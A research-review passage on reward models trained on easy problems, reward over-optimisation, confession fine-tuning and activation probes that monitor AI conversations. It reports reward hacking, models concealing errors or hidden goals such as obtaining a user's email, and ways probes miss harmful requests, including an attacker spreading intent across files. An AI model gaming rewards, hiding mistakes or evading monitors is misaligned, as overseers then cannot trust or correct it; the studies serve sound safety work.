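| Starting data | Further training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | None | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
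| PRM800K | Easy problems, checked answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| PRM800K | All problems, checked answers | 42.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| PRM800K | All problems, easy-trained reward model | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath | None | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| MetaMath | Easy problems, checked answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| MetaMath | All problems, checked answers | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| MetaMath | All problems, easy-trained reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

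With both datasets, the easy-trained reward model gave the highest accuracy, even compared with training on the correct answers to every hard problem. But the improvements on hard problems were small. Judging from the percentages, about 262 of the 500 test problems were at levels 4 and 5, so an increase from 12.2% to 14.9% means seven more problems solved, and an increase from 14.9% to 16.0% means three more. Of the 26 additional problems that the MetaMath model solved, 23 were easy.

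The results also depend on the training algorithm. Those above come from PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. With an alternative called DPO, training on easy problems alone also reached 34.0% on the full test. But when Sun and colleagues added the hard problems to DPO training, scored by the same reward model, accuracy on levels 4 and 5 fell to 10.7%, below the 14.9% before any reinforcement learning. The evidence that a reward model trained on easy problems can select good solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can teach a model to solve hard problems.

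### How training against a reward model moves its target

A reward model learns from one collection of answers, but training then changes the language model's answers to raise their scores, a shift that ordinary classifiers do not face. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the resulting loss as the difference between how well the reward model predicts people's preferences on its training answers and on the optimised model's answers.

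Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect of maximising reward under such a penalty as an exponential tilt. If the original model gives answer y with probability π₀(y), and the reward model scores it r(y), the best possible policy gives it with probability

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

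Here, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training itself causes the change in answers, which is a covariate shift towards those that the reward model overrates.

Suppose ordinary answers score 1, but one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that raises its score to 6. A test on 1,000 of the original model's answers would contain about one flawed answer, so the reward model would look excellent. The optimised model would give flawed answers 13% of the time with β = 1 and 96% of the time with β = 0.5.

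Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers has a similar effect without any training. In the same example, a set of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of including a flawed one, which would then be chosen, and a set of 1,024 has a 64% chance. Sun and colleagues found that choosing the single best-scored solution did worse than weighted voting, and suggested this kind of over-optimisation as a possible reason. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found over-optimisation both in reinforcement learning and in choosing the best of several answers.

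The overrated feature can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model learned to apologise persistently, and training collapsed. In *VeriGate* (2026), wrong mathematical answers whose steps scored high were generally longer than those whose steps scored low.

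*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured the effect for legal questions, using a hand-made formula that rewarded length, citations and legal vocabulary. Answers grew by 87 words on average. In the second half of training, the formula's average score was 1.02, while the average true reward was 0.03. The formula was deliberately crude, so this is an extreme case and does not show how far a trained reward model would go wrong.

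Sun and colleagues found that the model's answers changed considerably during reinforcement learning. One example problem asks for the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. Before training, the model wrote full sentences. Afterwards it wrote short lines beginning with "So", a style further from the reward model's training data. Both versions gave the answer 6, the area in square feet, instead of 864.

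Over-optimisation does not happen in every run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tracked a reward model over 100 steps of training and 25,600 answers, comparing each score with the known correct answer. The average score never exceeded the true accuracy. However, the language model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and flaws that did not appear in 100 steps might have appeared with longer training.

A common remedy is to collect labels for the new answers and retrain the reward model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) does this repeatedly, using written feedback from an expert, although a stronger language model stands in for the expert in its experiments. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round.

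This remedy is difficult to apply to a reward model trained on easy problems, because the new answers concern hard problems, which people cannot label reliably. Both the questions and the answers now differ from the training data, and a test on held-back easy problems measures neither change. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that developers need better ways to evaluate the hard task itself before they can validate an easier substitute. Hase and colleagues and Sun and colleagues could check their results only because someone already knew the answers to their hard questions.

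### Training a model to admit errors

Developers must also choose proxy data when they train a model to report its own mistakes. In a post on the forum LessWrong, based on a spring 2026 research programme, Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared two sources of mistakes. They used self-report fine-tuning, in which a model answers a question and is then asked whether it lied. The model is trained to confess when its answer was wrong and to stand by the answer when it was right.

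In one version, the wrong answers were mistakes the model, GPT-4.1, had made when it answered each question ten times. In the other, they were answers it had never chosen. The two versions used the same questions and wording, and each had 1,188 training examples in the multiple-choice format.

Training on the model's own mistakes transferred less well than training on answers it never gave, even though its own mistakes seem closer to the target condition. In one test, the researchers gave the model an answer, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. After training on answers it never gave, the model's confession rate was 48 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. After training on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, about the same as with no training. The model trained on answers it never gave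 was also much more likely to admit to a hidden goal, such as obtaining a user's email address.

That version had a serious side effect. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly, the model trained on answers it never gave was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the one trained on its own mistakes. Training on its own mistakes did little damage, whether the original model's error rate was essentially zero (the figure in the post's summary) or 9% (the figure in the main text). Chaurasia and colleagues attribute the side effect to the technique itself, which trains the model to give a false answer half the time.

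They could not explain the difference in honesty. One idea was that the model believed its own mistakes and so learned little from confessing them. But training on its frequent mistakes worked as well as training on its rare ones. Another idea was that the model had learned to reject only its own answers, but both versions rejected 89% of wrong answers from elsewhere.

The experiment used one model and mostly one random seed, and the concealment test had only 100 questions. The differences are large enough that chance probably doesn't explain all of them, but another model might behave differently.

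## Can generated conversations train classifiers for real ones?

Instead of training a language model to report its own mistakes, developers can have a separate classifier monitor its conversations. Probes are popular for this because they cost almost nothing to run. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers, it represents every token as a list of numbers, the token's activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results to score the token, and averages the scores over the conversation:

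score = (1/n) Σᵢ w·aᵢ

Here, aᵢ is the list of activations for token i, w is the list of weights, and n is the number of tokens. Training adjusts only the weights, so that positive conversations score higher than negative ones. The language model has already calculated the activations while answering the user, so the probe adds little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it needs about a millionth of the computation of a medium-sized language model that classifies the same conversation about as accurately.

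Training examples are harder to get. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that real labelled text is often scarce, costly or private, so developers generate text instead. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their roughly 8,000 examples in two steps. It first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and kinds of people. For each pair, it then wrote two messages as similar as possible in length, tone and language. The researchers used this procedure because simpler prompts had produced examples in which a few words gave away the label. They also removed the examples whose wording gave it away most clearly.

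Some of these shortcuts remained. The probe flagged a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". Still, the probe must have learned more than vocabulary, because a classifier that used only word frequencies did far worse on the test sets.

### Why subjective labels transfer worse

Generated text is much better training data for some tasks than for others. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten tasks. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 3,000 texts for each class, trained one classifier on generated texts and another on an equal number of real ones, and tested both on real texts. In a second version, they showed GPT-3.5-Turbo a few real examples before it wrote each text. They also asked 54 people to compare pairs of tasks and say which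 was more objective. The table gives F-scores for six of the tasks, from least to most subjective:

| Task | Real texts | Generated texts | Generated texts, with real examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Spam in text messages | 97.2% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Emotion in tweets | 77.7% | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Sarcasm in news | 89.9% | 51.1% | 63.6% |
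| Humour | 97.0% | 56.0% | 86.9% |

Training on generated texts lowered classifier scores by 3 to 6 points for spam and news topics, but by about 40 for sarcasm and humour. The sarcasm classifier was correct about 51% of the time, no better than guessing between two classes.

One explanation is concept shift. Whether a message is spam depends mostly on the message, but whether a joke is funny also depends on the reader. A single generator probably covers a narrower range of humour than the many people who wrote and labelled the real texts. Li and colleagues also found that, within a task, classifiers trained on generated text did better on examples whose labels people agreed on. This is weaker evidence for concept shift, because disputed examples are probably harder for any classifier.

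Showing the generator real examples recovered most of the loss for humour, which means much of that loss came from generating texts without them. For irony, the classifier trained on texts generated with real examples beat the one trained on real texts.

The real training data may also have had an advantage that explains part of the gap. It came from the same collection as the test texts, so a classifier could learn quirks of that collection as well as the task. An F-score of 97% is surprisingly high for something as subjective as humour. The generator is also several years old, and newer ones may do better. Factors other than subjectivity also affect how well generated data works. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Bonatti and colleagues, 2024) lists the prompt, the complexity of the task, and the quality, quantity and diversity of the generated text.

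"High-stakes" is also a subjective label. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations for McKenzie and colleagues, so a probe could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's interpretation of the term. The researchers labelled 20 conversations from each test set themselves, and agreed with GPT-4o on 87% and with each other on 78%. On a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, where the label often depends on cultural knowledge, the figures were 75% and 58%. The researchers had also removed conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, so the test sets are easier to classify than real traffic.

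### How many generated conversations does a probe need?

In an October 2026 preprint, Checkervarty measured how many generated conversations a probe needs to learn to recognise each of three concepts, namely high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them, usually with eight different samples of each size, and tested the probes on fourteen sets with 6,462 conversations in total.

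The table shows AUROC on the main model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, averaged over the four generators. Each generator's prompt described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The last column is for probes trained on the test distributions themselves.

| Concept | 10 examples | 80 examples | 350 examples | 590 examples | Trained on test distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
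| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | At least 0.98 |
| Instruction followed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

With 80 examples, the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes were already within a few hundredths of their plateau, while the instruction probes could still gain 0.13. The instruction results are averages over generators that differed widely. With 590 examples, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 for conversations by Nemotron-3-Ultra to 0.93 for those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But with 80 examples, conversations by Llama-3.3-70B gave a better instruction probe than those by DeepSeek, so the best generator depends on how many examples a developer plans to use.

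To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

AUROC(n) = L + (U − L) / [1 + (n/m)^(−k)]

Here, n is the number of examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets the curve's steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples needed for half of the total improvement. The median m was 22 for the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes and 164 for the instruction probes.

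If L is 0.5, U is 0.9 and k is 1, then with 80 examples a probe with a half-gain size (m) of 22 would reach an AUROC of 0.81, and one with a half-gain size of 164 would reach 0.63. Individual estimates of m are rough because the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten for about a third of the curves.

Instruction probes also improved more slowly on two of the three smaller language models that Checkervarty tried. On the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters, they barely learned the concept.

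The last column shows that this type of probe can recognise all three concepts, so the gap below 0.98 comes from the generated data. But 0.98 may be an unrealistic goal for real traffic, because a probe trained on a test distribution can also learn that distribution's quirks.

The results from generated data also depended on some labelled examples from the target. Checkervarty decided when to stop training by checking each probe on 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations from the same sources as the test sets. A developer who had only generated data would need another way to decide when to stop.

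### Why some concepts need more kinds of conversation

The six instruction test sets each cover a different way of failing to follow an instruction, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering an earlier question instead of the latest one. The four high-stakes test sets also differ from one another, ranging from doctors' notes to conversations in which an assistant uses software tools.

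When Checkervarty trained a probe only on generated conversations of the same kind as the test set, it needed similar amounts of data for all three concepts. The median half-gain size was about 7 conversations for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 11 for instructions. The difficulty of each kind of conversation therefore explains little of the gap between concepts.

The larger difference was in how well one kind substituted for another. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the others. The median AUROCs were:

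| Concept | Trained and tested on generated conversations | Trained on generated conversations, tested on the test sets | Trained and tested on conversations from the test sets' sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Instruction followed | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

A probe trained on unjustified refusals may simply learn to detect refusals, which would not help it detect replies that contradict a document. By contrast, a risky heart operation and a tornado warning seem to have something in common that a single high-stakes probe can detect.

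The figures of 0.98, 0.86 and 0.80 overstate how well this works outside the generated data, because the same model wrote both the training and the test conversations. But the order of the concepts is the same in all three columns. Checkervarty estimates that this limited substitution accounts for 79% of the difference in half-gain size between instructions and the other two concepts with generated data, and for 66% with conversations from the test sets' sources.

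Earlier work recommended generating many kinds of conversation rather than many examples of each kind, but these results suggest that the benefit of variety depends on the concept. When Checkervarty removed the test set's kind of conversation from the generated training data, the high-stakes probes kept a median of 95% of their improvement, the harmful-reply probes 90%, and the instruction probes 67%.

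A developer can use this test to estimate how much data a new concept needs. If there are K kinds of conversation and T is the AUROC for transfer between them, a mixed training set needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set of a single kind. The factor is 1 when any kind can replace any other (T = 1) and K when no kind helps with another (T = 0.5). For the six kinds of instruction conversation, the generated data give T = 0.80 and a factor of 3, but the median measured factor was about 6. The generated kinds resembled one another too closely. With conversations from the test sets' sources, the formula gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7.

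The generated version of the estimate needs no target data, but the developer must be able to list the kinds of conversation. A kind that nobody thinks of affects neither K nor T, however common it is in real traffic.

### Describing the expected traffic to the generator

Checkervarty also tried a prompt that defined the concept and gave an example but did not describe the test sets. With 590 training examples, including the description helped most for instructions, which had the lowest average AUROC without it, 0.71, compared with 0.84 with it. High-stakes probes scored 0.88 without the description and 0.93 with it, while harmful-reply probes scored about 0.89 either way.

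Training on more examples from the general prompt sometimes made the probe worse. The AUROC of instruction probes trained on conversations generated by Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590. These probes may have learned patterns in Llama's conversations that did not hold in the test sets.

Descriptions probably help less in practice, because Checkervarty wrote each one knowing how the test sets were built, and a developer would not have that knowledge about future traffic. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 read six of the test sets and wrote five deliberately different generator prompts for each. The choice of prompt changed the AUROC by only 0.01 on one set but by 0.23 on another.

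Generated conversations could not fully replace conversations from the test sets' sources, even when they were of the same kind as the test set. As more generated conversations of that kind were added to the training data, the probes' median AUROC levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the concept. With training conversations from the same source as the test set, it levelled off at 0.99 to 1.00.

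### Many test conversations are constructed too

None of the fourteen test sets is a random sample of a deployed model's traffic. In the instruction sets, conversations come in pairs that differ only in the final reply: one reply follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Some of the bad replies are templated refusals, and others paraphrase the reply to an earlier question. The tool-use set for high-stakes situations is itself machine-written.

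Pairing stops a probe from scoring above chance by recognising only the topic, since both members of a pair share the same question. But the pairs also make half of all replies failures, and the failures take only the forms the researchers built in. A real assistant may fail more subtly, for example by following four of five formatting rules.

The labels are also imperfect. When a language model audited disputed examples, it rejected the labels of about a fifth of those in the tool-use set. Label errors may be one reason probes scored lower on that set than on the other high-stakes sets.

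### Adding a few target conversations

A small number of labelled target conversations can make up for some of these differences. McKenzie and colleagues first trained probes on the generated conversations, then continued training them on examples from four of the six test sources. Probes trained only on generated data were less accurate than Llama-3.3-70B prompted to judge the conversations directly, but probes that were also trained on enough target examples outperformed it.

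Pooling the two kinds of data from the start gave somewhat worse results than training on them one after the other, even though the researchers included every target example five times in the pool. With 32 target examples, these copies would make up only about 2% of the pool, so the generated data may have had too much weight.

The target examples also included equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. If high-stakes conversations were rare in real traffic, building such a set from it would take far more labelling.

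Some differences from the training data don't require new examples. In a January 2026 course project, Wiryadi translated the test sets into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data. On one language model, the mean AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896.

### From short prompts to very long ones

Conversation length can matter far more than language. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their harmful training prompts were mostly short, with fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long test prompts had up to about a million. Some of the results were:

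| Probe | Training prompts | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Short | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Short | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe | Short and long | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Windowed maximum | Short | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | Short | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

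An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens, having learned to give relevant ones more weight. When trained on short prompts, it missed 10% of the short harmful prompts but 88% of the long ones. Adding long prompts to its training data cut the miss rate on long harmful prompts to 1.3%, but training then cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the system had to keep moving data in and out.

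The windowed-maximum probe, trained without any long examples, missed only 3% of the long harmful prompts. It calculates a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the prompt's score.

To see why this works, suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose total score is above 0. Suppose also that the attention probe gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one.

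| How the probe combines token scores | 100 other tokens | 999,900 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention-weighted average | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The attention probe easily detects the request in the short prompt, but misses it once there are more than 50,000 other tokens. Each ordinary token has little weight, but together they outweigh the request. The highest window score stays the same however much text surrounds that window.

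But a longer prompt also has more windows that could trigger a false alarm. If each window in a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of doing so, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm about 0.01% of the time, and one of a million tokens about 10% of the time. Kramár and colleagues saw this effect in their probes. A version that used 20 separate maxima over single tokens missed none of the long harmful prompts but flagged 82% of the long harmless ones.

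The redesigned probe and the attention probe trained on long prompts performed too similarly to say which is better. After removing prompts that overlapped with the training data, Kramár and colleagues had at most 436 long harmful prompts, so the difference between 1.3% and 3.0% is at most about seven prompts. The improvement from 88% to either figure is far too large to be due to chance.

### When classifier design can replace target data

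A windowed maximum works without long training examples because the developers built in the assumption that, in the target condition, a harmful passage makes a prompt harmful whatever else the prompt contains. This assumption suits a request for an attack program hidden in a large body of code, but it is less suitable for a security report that quotes the same request, because harmless context cannot lower the maximum.

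The assumption was less useful for high-stakes situations. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a windowed maximum, but plain and weighted averages did better overall. They suggest that the whole conversation often determines how much is at stake. Their conversations had at most 4,000 tokens, so dilution was also less of a problem. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that an ordinary attention probe did very well on public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source.

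The long prompts for the Gemini probes also fitted the assumption unusually well, because the researchers had assembled them artificially. They took short harmful requests, had Gemini reproduce related public code, and placed each request before the code, after it, or just before its last section, so the harmful part was always short and in one place. An attacker's real project might spread its purpose over many files, each harmless by itself, and a ten-token window could miss it.
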